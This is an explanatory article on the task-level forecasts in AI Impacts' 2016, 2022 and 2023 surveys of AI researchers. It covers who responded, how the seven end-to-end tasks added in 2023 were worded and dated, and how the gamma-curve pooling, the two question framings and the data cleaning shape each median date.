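# Task milestones in surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2023

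## What are these surveys, and what did they ask about single tasks?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a series of questionnaires in which AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, and its academic collaborators ask AI researchers how fast they expect the field to advance and what they expect to come of it. The first three rounds took place in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Many of the questions are about when AI will reach a milestone. Some milestones are very large, such as machines becoming better than people at all work. Others are single tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay, winning the World Series of Poker or building a website that takes payments.

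### Who answered

Katja Grace of AI Impacts worked on all three rounds. For the 2016 survey, she and her colleague John Salvatier joined Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, who were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at Yale. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*).

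Six years later Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the survey again with almost the same questions. Another team was planning to survey the same population, so the two teams randomly split the researchers who had published at the two conferences in 2021. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that about 4,271 people in its half were contacted and 738 responded, some of them only partially.

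The 2023 survey was much larger, because the organisers invited researchers who had published at six venues instead of two and no longer had to share the pool. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded. The results first appeared as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The journal version, published under the same title in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), also includes the 2022 results.

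| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 5 to 24 October 2023 |
| People invited | 2015 authors at NIPS and ICML | Random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 2022 authors at six venues |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Tasks in the questionnaire | 32 | 32 | 39 |
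| Answers per task | 24 to 52 | Roughly 100 (estimate, explained below) | About 250 |

With response rates like these, the people who replied could differ from those who did not. The organisers tried to limit this by keeping the invitations vague, so that nobody would decide to take part because of a firm opinion about AI timelines. They also paid respondents. In 2023 they offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, then extended the offer to everyone after the paid group had a substantially higher response rate.

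They also looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. In the 2016 survey, respondents were somewhat more junior, averaging 8.6 years in the field against 11.1 for non-respondents, and about 2,740 citations against 4,530. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, although both are statistically significant in their table. In the 2023 survey, highly cited researchers were again less likely to respond, with those who had at least 1,000 citations responding at 69% of the base rate. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

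It is not clear that this affected the results much. In both 2016 and 2023, neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on when people expected human-level AI. The 2023 survey also did not attract mainly enthusiasts, since only 7.6% of those asked said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when such AI would arrive. But these checks were about human-level AI, so they don't directly show whether a fuller sample would have given different dates for laundry or poker.

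### The yardstick: high-level machine intelligence

The survey's best-known question concerns "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents in 2022 and 2023 were also told to set aside jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents had to assume that no major disruption would halt scientific work.

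The analysts used each person's answers to estimate a curve of how likely that person thought HLMI was to arrive by each future year, then averaged the curves. This average is the pooled forecast, and the year it reaches 50% is the median date. The median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

Older articles give 2059 for the 2022 survey, the date on the original results page that AI Impacts put online in August 2022. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote to the 2023 preprint that small changes to the code and better data cleaning moved the date to 2060. The same forecast can also give different impressions as a calendar year and as a distance from the survey. Between 2016 and 2022 the calendar date barely moved, but HLMI went from 45 years ahead to about 37 because six years had passed. By 2023 it was 24 years ahead.

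### Why ask about laundry as well?

A forecast that gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2061 is very hard to check. Unless HLMI comes early, nobody will know for decades whether the researchers had any insight, and by then the answer will be of little use. Task forecasts can be checked much sooner. In the 2016 survey, the pooled forecasts gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years. Grace and colleagues gave this as a reason for optimism about expert forecasting, because near-term milestones would supply "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts".

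Concrete questions are also useful because answers to abstract ones depend heavily on wording. The organisers asked some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two events look nearly identical, but in the 2023 survey the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The gap exceeded sixty years in the earlier surveys too. Grace and colleagues write in the journal version that they do not know what accounts for it. A question about folding shirts should leave less room for people to imagine different things, though the way the date is asked for still matters. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and half gave years for fixed probabilities, and these two framings produced different forecasts.

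### What "feasible" means

Respondents estimated when each task would become *feasible*. A task counted as feasible once at least one of the best-resourced labs "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. Respondents were asked to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

The laundry task reads in full: "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee." Suppose that in March a leading robotics lab has the knowledge and equipment to build a working folder by the following January, if it moved enough people onto the project. The task is then feasible in March, although no such machine exists. If the lab goes ahead, the first demonstration comes in January. If the lab works on something else, the demonstration may come years later or not at all, but the March date is still correct. Use in shops is a further step, since a shop will want a machine that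 costs less than an employee and does not break down. The definition of feasibility sets no limit on cost, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper than human labour.

This makes the forecasts easier to confirm than to refute. A public demonstration that meets the full description shows that the task was feasible by then, and probably some months before. The absence of a demonstration shows much less, because it may only mean that no well-funded lab wanted to try. A long absence is fairly good evidence that a task can't yet be done if the task has obvious commercial value, such as telephone banking, but it is weak evidence for a task like beating the best human players at Angry Birds.

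### The tasks

The organisers developed the 2016 questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers. The 32 tasks in that survey cover a wide spread of abilities, and all 32 came back in 2022 and 2023. In short form they are:

| Area | Repeated tasks (2016, 2022 and 2023) |
| --- | --- |
| Language and speech | Translate text as well as a fluent but untrained person; translate a newly discovered language using one bilingual document; translate speech in a new language learned from subtitled films; transcribe accented speech in noise; read text aloud like a voice actor; provide telephone banking |
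| Images and video | Group pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes; recognise an object after seeing one labelled picture; turn a short video of a scene into a realistic video from another angle |
| Answering questions | Easily googled facts; easily googled open-ended questions; factual questions with no definite answer |
| Writing and music | High-school history essay; *New York Times* best-seller; US Top 40 song; new song that passes for a particular artist's |
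| Mathematics and science | Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition for students; produce theorems that top journals would publish; work out the physical laws of a virtual world |
| Programming | Write readable Python code for a simple algorithm; learn to sort lists much longer than any in training |
| Games | Go, with no more practice games than a top human has played; StarCraft II from video of the screen; Angry Birds; all Atari games; half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play; any new computer game after 10 minutes' play; the World Series of Poker; explaining a machine's moves to a layman |
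| Robotics | Fold laundry; assemble any LEGO set from instructions; beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets |

The full wording matters a good deal more than these labels suggest. In the abstract of their 2016 paper, Grace and colleagues write that researchers expect AI to "outperform humans" at translating languages by 2024. The task behind that date asks only for translation about as good as that of someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating. Elsewhere the standard is a novice, a median shop employee, or the best player in the world. (The abstract also has a date for driving a truck. That comes from a separate set of questions about whole occupations, which also covered surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and it is not one of the 32 tasks.)

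Grace and colleagues say the task wording was identical across the three surveys, apart from minor edits between 2016 and 2022 to keep the descriptions accurate. The published lists support this. In the task about sorting long lists, respondents in 2016 read that Neural Turing Machines, an early type of network with its own memory, "have not been able to do this", while later respondents read this only about the *original* Neural Turing Machines. Other background notes did not change, so people answering in October 2023 still read that "currently" deep networks often need hundreds of examples to learn to classify something. The organisers also kept every task on the list, even if they thought AI had already achieved it.

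The journal version gives the wrong number of tasks for the 2016 survey. It compares later forecasts with "the 18 tasks asked in 2016", but the table in the 2016 paper lists 32, each with its own number of answers. The figure of 18 probably comes from the 2016 paper's main chart, which appears to show only the 18 tasks that a short label could describe.

For the 2023 survey the organisers added seven tasks, which brought the total to 39. Each describes a whole piece of work that an AI system must carry through from a brief instruction or a set of given materials, with no more input from humans:

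- build a website that handles payments, including the secure payment integration;
- download and fine-tune an open-source large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), meaning train it further so that it scores better on a chosen benchmark;
- find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source project;
- replicate a published machine-learning study;
- carry out a new machine-learning study and write the paper;
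- install the electrical wiring in a new house;
- solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

Two of these seven end-to-end tasks, the payment website and the fine-tuning task, are among the best known of all the tasks because Grace and colleagues used them as the examples in their abstract. The 2016 and 2022 surveys didn't ask about any of the seven, so there are no earlier forecasts for them, and changes in the survey's dates over time can be tracked only for the other 32 tasks.

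### How many answers stand behind a date

To keep the questionnaire short, the organisers gave each respondent only a few of the task questions, chosen at random. In 2023, each respondent got four tasks, which yielded around 250 answers per task.

The 2016 survey had far fewer answers per task, ranging from 24 for the StarCraft task to 52 for the task about the laws of a virtual world. With 24 answers, each person's curve makes up about 4% of the pooled forecast, so two or three people with unusual views can shift the median date noticeably. The headline figure of 352 respondents is therefore no guide to how reliable any one of the 2016 task dates is.

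The published totals for 2022 allow only an estimate of the number of answers per task. Grace and colleagues started with 5,218 answers to timing questions of all kinds, from 711 people, and discarded about 220 as incomplete or illogical. Subtracting the answers about HLMI and occupations leaves roughly 3,300 for the 32 tasks, or about 100 each. The same subtraction for 2023 gives just under 260 per task, close to the published figure, so the method seems sound enough for a rough estimate.

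In 2022, AI Impacts assigned questions at random except to people who had taken part in the 2016 survey or a related 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. Those people received the questions they had answered before, so that AI Impacts could also compare the same individuals over time. A change in a task's predicted date from one survey to the next therefore mostly reflects differences between two groups of researchers, and only to a small extent particular people changing their minds.

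## Which end-to-end tasks were added in 2023, and when were they expected?

The seven end-to-end tasks leave more of the work to the machine than most of the repeated tasks do. One repeated task, for example, is to write Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, given a specification and some examples, which amounts to writing a single function. Building a website that takes payments, one of the end-to-end tasks, requires writing many such pieces, making them work together and fixing what breaks.

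According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers refined the new questions over several rounds of interviews with computer-science graduate students and others. The wording is still loose in places, and for some tasks this affects what the expected date means.

### The tasks and their dates

The table follows the full descriptions that Grace and colleagues print in an appendix to the journal version, in order of date.

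| Task | What the AI system gets | What it has to deliver | Standard | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment website | A set of specifications | A website built from scratch, with frontend, backend and secure payment integration | It can handle payments | 2028 or earlier |
| Fine-tuning | A one-sentence description of the task | A fine-tuned version of an existing open-source language model, which the system downloads itself | A better score on a benchmark metric fixed in advance | 2028 or earlier |
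| Security flaw | A one-sentence description of the task | A flaw found and patched in an open-source project | The project has over 100,000 users | 2033 or earlier |
| Replication | A study published at a leading machine-learning conference | A replication of that study | The rules of the ML Reproducibility Challenge | 2035 (12 years ahead) |
| House wiring | A one-sentence description, plus whatever information a human would get | Electrical wiring physically installed in a new home | None stated | 2040 (17 years ahead) |
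| Study and paper | A one-sentence research question in machine learning | A study that bears on the question, and a paper about it | Good enough that a leading conference could accept it | 2042 (19 years ahead) |
| Unsolved mathematics | A list of long-standing unsolved problems | A solution to one of them | None beyond solving it | 2050 (27 years ahead) |

Only the last four dates are specific years. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues list the six tasks with median dates more than ten years away and give the distance for each, and four of those six are end-to-end tasks. The calendar years in the table are these distances added to 2023, so rounding could put any of them a year out. (The same passage of the preprint also has a sentence saying that all but *four* tasks fell within ten years. The journal version corrects this to six.)

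The other three dates are upper limits. The abstract gives 2028 or earlier for the website and fine-tuning tasks. The security-flaw task isn't among the six late tasks, so its median date can't be later than about 2033.

A chart in the journal version appears to list the tasks in order of date, since every milestone with a date in the text falls in the right place. If so, the website is the 14th earliest of the 39 tasks, just after StarCraft II and just before telephone banking, fine-tuning is 18th, and the security flaw is 33rd, the latest of the tasks respondents expected within ten years.

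The same chart has a bar for each task, running from the year in which the pooled forecast reaches 25% to the year in which it reaches 75%. Grace and colleagues describe these ranges as wide but don't list the years. Readers can calculate the exact endpoints from the anonymised responses, which AI Impacts has released. The bars show how uncertain the respondents were about the future and are not margins of error, so surveying ten times as many people would not shorten them unless the extra people were more certain or agreed more.

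For HLMI, the text gives two points on the curve, with the pooled forecast reaching 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% year alone doesn't show that respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within four years of the survey. Tom Adamczewski argues in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that summaries should give two points on the distribution, not just the 50% year. That seems right for single tasks too, and "2035" for the replication task is best read as the middle of a broad spread.

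### Where the wording is loose

The payment website had to handle payments through a secure integration, but respondents had to decide for themselves how secure, large and polished it should be. The description would cover a one-page shop selling a single product or, if the specifications called for it, a marketplace with thousands of sellers and refunds in many currencies.

The specifications can also contain a lot of human work. Four of the other tasks start from a single sentence (the wiring task adds information about the house), but the website's specifications could be anywhere from two to two hundred pages long. It is unclear what "from scratch" excludes. Developers normally connect a shop to an existing payment company, and the word "integration" suggests this is allowed. A site that hands the whole transaction to that company is a much smaller job than one that processes card details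 itself.

The fine-tuning task does have a measurable standard, but it is very low: the model only has to improve on one benchmark metric, by any amount. If the original model solves 412 of a benchmark's 1,000 school mathematics problems, a fine-tuned model that solves 415 meets the standard, although the difference could easily be luck. It would meet the standard even if it had become worse at everything else. The description also doesn't forbid training on the benchmark's own questions, which researchers would regard as cheating.

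Taken literally, this task was already close to routine programming in 2023. If the chart is in date order, respondents still expected it later than the website and telephone banking tasks. They may have been thinking of something more demanding, such as a system that chooses suitable data, detects when training goes wrong and produces a model people would want to use. Whether the task counts as done could depend on which version is meant.

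In the security task, the figure of 100,000 users applies to the project, not the flaw, which can be trivial. The system can succeed by finding one flaw in one project. The one-sentence description may or may not name the project or hint at where in the code to look. It could be as specific as "Find and fix a weakness in how this library checks passwords" or as vague as "make some popular program safer", and the first is a far easier assignment.

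Replication has the firmest standard of the seven because Grace and colleagues took it from the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers test whether published results hold up when repeated. The main uncertainty is whether the study comes with code and data. If it does, much of the job is getting the code to run and checking the numbers. If only the paper is available, the system has to rebuild the experiment from a description that often leaves out important details.

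For the wiring task, respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as success. Presumably most of them imagined wiring that works and would pass an inspection. Unlike the laundry task, the wiring task has no speed requirement, so a robot that took three months to wire one house would satisfy it.

In the study-and-paper task, a human chooses the research question, so the system does not have to identify one worth studying. The paper must be one that "could be accepted" at a leading conference. Reviewers often disagree, and they sometimes accept mediocre papers, so a system that had one in twenty of its papers accepted would arguably qualify.

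The same doubt about reliability applies to all seven tasks. None of their descriptions contains "routinely" or any equivalent, whereas one of the repeated tasks is to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, including thinking up the theorems. One respondent might have dated the first success and another the point at which a user could rely on the system, and those could be years apart.

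The mathematics task is broader than the label Grace and colleagues give it in their charts, "Millennium Prize", which refers to the problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The full text gives those problems as one example of a suitable list and a book of unsolved problems for the twenty-first century as another. The system has to solve only one problem, and it can presumably pick the easiest on the list. Readers who see only the chart label will therefore think the 2050 date refers to a harder task than the one respondents read.

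Experts disagree widely even on a narrower question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Different people answered a differently worded question two years later, so the figures can't confirm or correct the 2050 date, but they suggest that a single year is a poor summary of expert opinion on this task.

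### What the order suggests

Four of the seven end-to-end tasks had median dates more than ten years away, compared with two of the 32 repeated tasks (working out the physical laws of a virtual world, at 12 years, and producing publishable theorems, at 22). The requirement to work without human help can't by itself explain the late dates, because respondents expected the payment website and the fine-tuning task at about the same time as much smaller jobs.

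Three of the tasks are pieces of AI research, and their median dates are later the more the system has to work out for itself. In the fine-tuning task (2028 or earlier), the system starts with a finished model and a number to improve. In the replication task (2035), it has a design to follow and a result to compare its own with, but may have to reconstruct everything in between. In the study-and-paper task (2042), it starts with only a question and must design the experiment, run it, interpret the outcome and write it up.

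It is harder to find one principle that explains all seven dates. Ease of checking could explain why two tasks came early, since a program can test whether a payment goes through or a benchmark score has risen, but the mathematics task came last even though mathematicians can check a proof. Difficulty for people doesn't explain the whole order either. Nobody has solved the problems on the mathematics lists, but respondents also put wiring a house, which electricians do every week, later than replicating a research paper, which takes specialist training. Doubts about robots probably explain the wiring date in part, though respondents expected robots to fold laundry and assemble LEGO sets within ten years. Wiring a house also involves moving around a building site, handling cable in tight spaces and adapting to a different layout each time.

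The security flaw task has the strangest position on the chart. If the chart is in date order, respondents expected a robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets before they expected an AI system to find and patch one security flaw in a popular open-source project. Programmers fix such flaws all the time, and the task description doesn't require a serious one.

These comparisons are rough because nobody ranked the seven tasks. If the organisers drew each respondent's four tasks evenly at random, only about 22 of the 2,778 respondents would have received both the replication task and the study-and-paper task. The order therefore comes from comparing mostly separate groups of about 250 people, each with its own idea of what the task involved. Chance differences in who got which question are unlikely to explain a gap of 15 years, such as the one between replication and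 unsolved mathematics, but they could explain the two years between the wiring and the research paper.

### Writing a paper and being an AI researcher

Respondents gave much later dates in answer to another of the survey's questions about automating AI research. Grace and colleagues asked a subset of 774 respondents when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would become "fully automatable", meaning that machines could do them better and more cheaply than people.

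The date for "AI researcher" appears only as a point on the chart. Going by the order of the rows, it falls between the mathematics task (2050) and the full automation of labour (2116). That is at least eight years, and possibly several decades, after the 2042 date for the study and paper.

Some of the gap is reasonable, because the standard for automating the occupation is higher. A system that turned a one-sentence question into an acceptable paper, but used two million dollars' worth of computing each time, would pass the study-and-paper test, which has no limit on cost. It would not make the occupation automatable, because a human researcher is far cheaper. The system would also have to do the job better than people, while the task only requires a paper that barely gets into a conference. The job also includes work that the task leaves out, such as choosing the questions, persuading colleagues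 that a project is worth the money, and dropping projects that aren't working.

These differences can't explain the whole gap, though. HLMI sets the same standard for every task, including all of an AI researcher's tasks, and its median date is 2047. If respondents had treated the questions consistently, the higher standard could have moved the date for AI researchers from 2042 to no later than 2047. The rest of the gap must come from how the organisers asked the questions or from who answered them.

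In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations for the similar gap between HLMI and the full automation of labour, and some of them could apply here:

- Respondents may have read "automatable" as meaning that employers would actually replace people, although the instructions told them to think about feasibility. This seems quite plausible for "AI researcher", since it is easy to imagine laboratories keeping human researchers long after they have stopped needing them.
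- Thinking through specific occupations may have changed people's expectations. Respondents considered all four occupations as a group, so their answers about surgeons or salespeople could have influenced their answers about AI researchers.
- Respondents may have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work. This could matter a great deal for surgeons, but it has little relevance to people who work mostly at computers.
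- Respondents may have expected wars or other disruptions to hold science back. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that this would not happen. The instruction could help to explain why HLMI is earlier than the occupation, but it can't explain why the paper is earlier, because neither the task questions nor the occupation questions included it.

Respondents were also predicting when their own profession would be automated, which may have affected their answers. People know the awkward, unwritten parts of their own job much better than those of other jobs, and they may also prefer to think of it as hard to replace. When asked for an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, respondents most often gave answers in the category "Computer and Mathematical" (91 answers). This is only weak evidence, because the category covers many jobs and respondents may have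 named the work they knew best.

Respondents seem to have found the "AI researcher" question difficult. In the fixed-probabilities framing, it was the most skipped question in the survey: 90.3% of those who saw it answered, against an average of 96% per question. Among people who received that framing, the trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the most extreme answers) was also about 22 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey, with a confidence interval of roughly 9 to 35 years. The corresponding change for HLMI was about 12 years. "AI researcher" is also the only one of the four occupations whose date was earlier in 2023 than in 2016.

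In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi objects to the occupation dates on different grounds. He finds it bizarre to suppose that AI could do AI research better and more cheaply than humans for two generations while the world went on as normal. If machines could do the research that improves machines, one would expect them to be able to do the remaining occupations fairly quickly. Respondents may have had reasons to expect a delay, such as slow progress in robotics, but none appear in their answers.

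The study-and-paper date is the more useful of the two for tracking progress because people can observe whether a system turns a question into a paper, even if "could be accepted" is vague. But 2042 is not a forecast for the automation of AI research. Respondents who thought machines would write decent papers by then may also have thought that people would still choose the topics and do most of the work.

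### Did the 2024 survey ask about these tasks again?

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024, but the results were not published until September 2026. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described the results as "coming soon".

The Hungarian business site Portfolio.hu reports that the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before. They received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people invited by mistake. They believe that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at those venues.

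The median date for HLMI was 2042, down from 2047 in the 2023 survey. For the full automation of labour it was 2098, down from 2116. The gap between them shrank from 69 years to 56, and according to Portfolio.hu the authors still do not know why it is so large.

Neither Portfolio.hu nor the Czech technology site SMARTmania gives dates for any of the seven end-to-end tasks. SMARTmania's article, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, mentions the survey mainly for its question about human extinction. Neither article makes clear whether the questionnaire included the seven tasks. If it did, the answers would provide a second set of dates and the first chance to see whether researchers had changed their minds about the payment website or the research paper.

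The new HLMI date of 2042 is five years earlier than the previous one, but it doesn't show how far the dates for the end-to-end tasks have moved. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the repeated tasks moved by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. At most, the new HLMI date suggests that the older date for the study and paper, also 2042, might no longer fit, because machines should be able to write an acceptable conference paper some time before they can do *every* task better than people.

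## How is a median date computed from the answers?

A median date is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%. In their 2017 paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues describe how they fit and average the curves. They used the same method for the later surveys.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of numbers for a task, and each pair joins a number of years to a probability. Someone in the fixed-probabilities framing might answer the laundry question by writing that the chance of feasibility reaches 10% in 3 years, 50% in 8 years and 90% in 20 years. Someone in the fixed-years framing sees 10, 20 and 50 years and might answer 60%, 85% and 98%. (For HLMI the last of these is 40 years, a mistake from an earlier survey that the organisers kept for consistency.)

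The analysts can't average these answers directly, because half the respondents supply years and the other half supply probabilities. A curve puts both kinds of answer into the same form, since it gives a probability for every future year. The curves come from a family called the gamma distribution:

F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θ^k)) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

Here t is the number of years after the survey, and F(t) is the probability that the task is feasible by then. x takes every value from 0 to t, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The number k sets the shape of the curve, and θ, measured in years, sets how far it stretches into the future. Γ(k) is a scaling factor that makes F(t) approach 100% as t increases.

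The analysts choose k and θ separately for each respondent by least squares. If the three answers are the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, they look for the curve that makes this sum as small as possible:

S = (F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually can't pass through all three points, so the fit is a compromise.

For most tasks, the curve also has to fill in a period that half the respondents weren't asked about. The earliest date in the fixed-years framing is ten years away, but 33 of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey had median dates within ten years. Suppose two people both give a task an 80% chance within 10 years and a 100% chance within 50, but for 20 years one says 96% and the other 98%. The fitted curves reach 50% after about 4.3 years for the first person and 5.4 years for the second. A difference of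 two percentage points in the 20-year answer has moved the median by about a year, within a period neither person was asked about.

### From many curves to one date

The pooled forecast P(t) is the plain average of the n respondents' curves:

P(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

If P(t) reaches 0.5 at t = T, the median date is the year of the survey plus T.

In an invented example, three respondents have medians of 2, 4 and 50 years. Their curves are exponential, the simplest kind of gamma curve (k = 1). An exponential curve that reaches 50% after m years has the formula F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

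| Respondent | Chance within 4 years | Chance within 5.2 years | Chance within 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median of 2 years | 75% | 84% | 99.9% |
| Median of 4 years | 50% | 59% | 97% |
| Median of 50 years | 5% | 7% | 24% |
| Pooled forecast | 43% | 50% | 74% |

At 5.2 years the sum is 0.835 + 0.594 + 0.070 = 1.499, and a third of that is almost exactly 0.5, so the pooled median is about 5.2 years. The middle respondent's median is 4 years, and the mean of the three medians is 18.7 years.

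The pooled median is so much earlier than 18.7 years because the analysts average probabilities, not years. The third respondent's low probability lowers the average at 5.2 years, but that probability can't go below zero, however late a date they have in mind. The pooled median is later than the middle respondent's because, at 4 years, the third respondent's probability is much further below 50% than the first's is above it.

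With real answers, the difference can go the other way. In the 2023 survey, according to AI Impacts, the middle answer in the fixed-probabilities framing was a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, while the pooled forecast for that framing reached 50% after 17. In the fixed-years framing, the middle respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while the pooled forecast reached 50% after 34. So a median date is not the same as the date by which half the researchers expected a task to be feasible.

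### Why no task can have a date in the past

Every gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, because F(0) = 0 whatever the values of k and θ. The pooled forecast therefore starts at zero too, and the median date can't be earlier than the survey.

This makes it hard to record the opinion that AI can already do a task. In the fixed-years framing, someone who thinks so can only answer 100% for all three years. Any curve that rises to nearly 100% within ten years fits those answers almost perfectly, so they don't determine whether the curve should reach 50% after one month or after five years. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the natural answer is zero years for all three probabilities. But every gamma curve gives a probability of zero at zero years, so all of them fit equally badly and least squares can't distinguish between them.

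Even if the curve recorded that opinion perfectly, the effect on the pooled median would be limited unless many respondents shared it. If the first respondent in the example were certain that the task was already feasible, and the curve could show this, the median would fall only from 5.2 to 3.5 years. This matters for several of the repeated tasks, which AI may already have been able to do when the later surveys asked about them.

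### What the published ranges measure

In the worked example, the pooled forecast reaches 25% at 1.8 years and 75% at about 22.7 years. The survey's charts show the range between these two percentages as a bar. The range would be the same if 300 people had answered instead of three, with 100 holding each of the three views.

A range can be wide because each respondent is unsure, or because each is fairly sure of a different date. The range combines both effects, so its width alone doesn't measure how much the researchers disagree.

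Sampling error is the amount by which the date would change if a different set of researchers from the same population had answered. Grace and colleagues estimated it for the 2016 survey by bootstrapping. They drew respondents at random from the actual sample, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and recalculated the pooled forecast. They did this 10,000 times and reported the band that held 95% of the results. This band narrows as more people answer, which is why the band for HLMI was narrower in 2023 than in 2022.

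The charts of task dates don't include such bands. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues publish the closest guide, a comparison of the 2022 and 2023 answers from people in the fixed-probabilities framing. For laundry, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about three years later to about five years earlier. The comparison leaves out half the respondents and uses a trimmed mean, so it doesn't apply directly to the pooled date. It still suggests that small changes in a single task's date could easily be due to chance.

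### How much the framing matters

Respondents' answers differ between the two framings, although a person with settled, consistent beliefs would give answers on the same curve in either. In the 2023 survey, the 837 people in the fixed-years framing put HLMI 34 years ahead, and the 875 in the fixed-probabilities framing put it 17 years ahead. The combined figure is 24 years, which isn't halfway between the two because the analysts average the curves and not the dates.

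The fitted curves probably did not cause the gap. In the fixed-years framing, the mean answer was 34.7% for 20 years and 54.6% for 40 years, according to AI Impacts. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% after about 35 years, close to the result from the gamma curves.

The size of the framing effect is less clear for single tasks. Grace and colleagues report in their 2017 paper that framing affected all the prediction questions in the 2016 survey, including those about tasks. The journal version reports that fixed-years answers also gave systematically later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it doesn't give separate dates for the two framings of any task.

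The nearest available figure is for an occupation, retail salesperson. Tom Adamczewski's report for AI Impacts shows that the median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave full automation of that job a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities framing, 2043 was at the 85th percentile of the answers, so only about 15% of respondents gave a later date for a 50% chance. This is a large gap for a question much narrower than HLMI. The task dates don't necessarily differ by a factor of two as well, since many of the tasks were much closer to being done.

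One possible cause is that the numbers in the question work as a hint. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may assume that these are the sensible periods, and so be reluctant to put 95% on the first of them. Respondents who fill in the number of years themselves don't see these periods and can give a much shorter one, such as 2 years.

The analysts give the two framings equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate. Grace and colleagues note that earlier surveys about human-level AI used fixed probabilities, that psychologists who study forecasting use fixed years, and that this research doesn't clearly show which works better. Averaging is reasonable, but if one framing is badly biased, roughly half of that bias remains in the combined date. Equal weighting helps with comparisons over time, because a bias that stays the same from one survey to the next shouldn't create a change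 by itself.

### How the analysts clean the answers

Some data-cleaning rules can change the median date. A few respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing write "never" or "infinity" instead of a number. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100 million years. Deleting them would have removed the most sceptical respondents and made the dates earlier. If 20% of respondents think a task will never be feasible, the other 80% must give it an average probability of 62.5% for the pooled forecast to reach 50%.

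The exact replacement hardly matters, as long as it is large. If the third respondent in the worked example had a median of 1,000 years instead of 50, the pooled median would be 5.8 years, and it would still be 5.8 with 100 million years. Averaging the years would give absurd results. In the 2023 survey, respondents were asked how many years it would take for the full automation of labour to become 50% likely. Their mean answer was about 784,000 years, although the middle answer was 70.

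(For the 2022 survey, the journal version describes two different rules. One passage has the same 100 million years, while another has the highest number that any other respondent gave. This probably made no visible difference to the dates.)

Some respondents write a calendar year where the question asks for a number of years. Taken literally, an answer of "2033" in the 2023 survey would put the task in the year 4056, which has nearly the same effect as "never". The analysts treat any number between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year and subtract the year of the survey, so 2033 becomes 10, which is clearly what most of these respondents meant. But the rule would turn an answer of "2020", from someone who thought the task was already feasible, into minus three years, which a gamma curve can't represent.

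The analysts also delete answers in which the probability falls as time passes, such as 50% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 20% within 50. People who answer this way have probably divided 100% among three periods instead of giving the total chance by each year. The 2023 survey had 555 such answers, out of 17,793 answers to timing questions of all kinds. The analysts removed another 117 because the probabilities added up to 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere.

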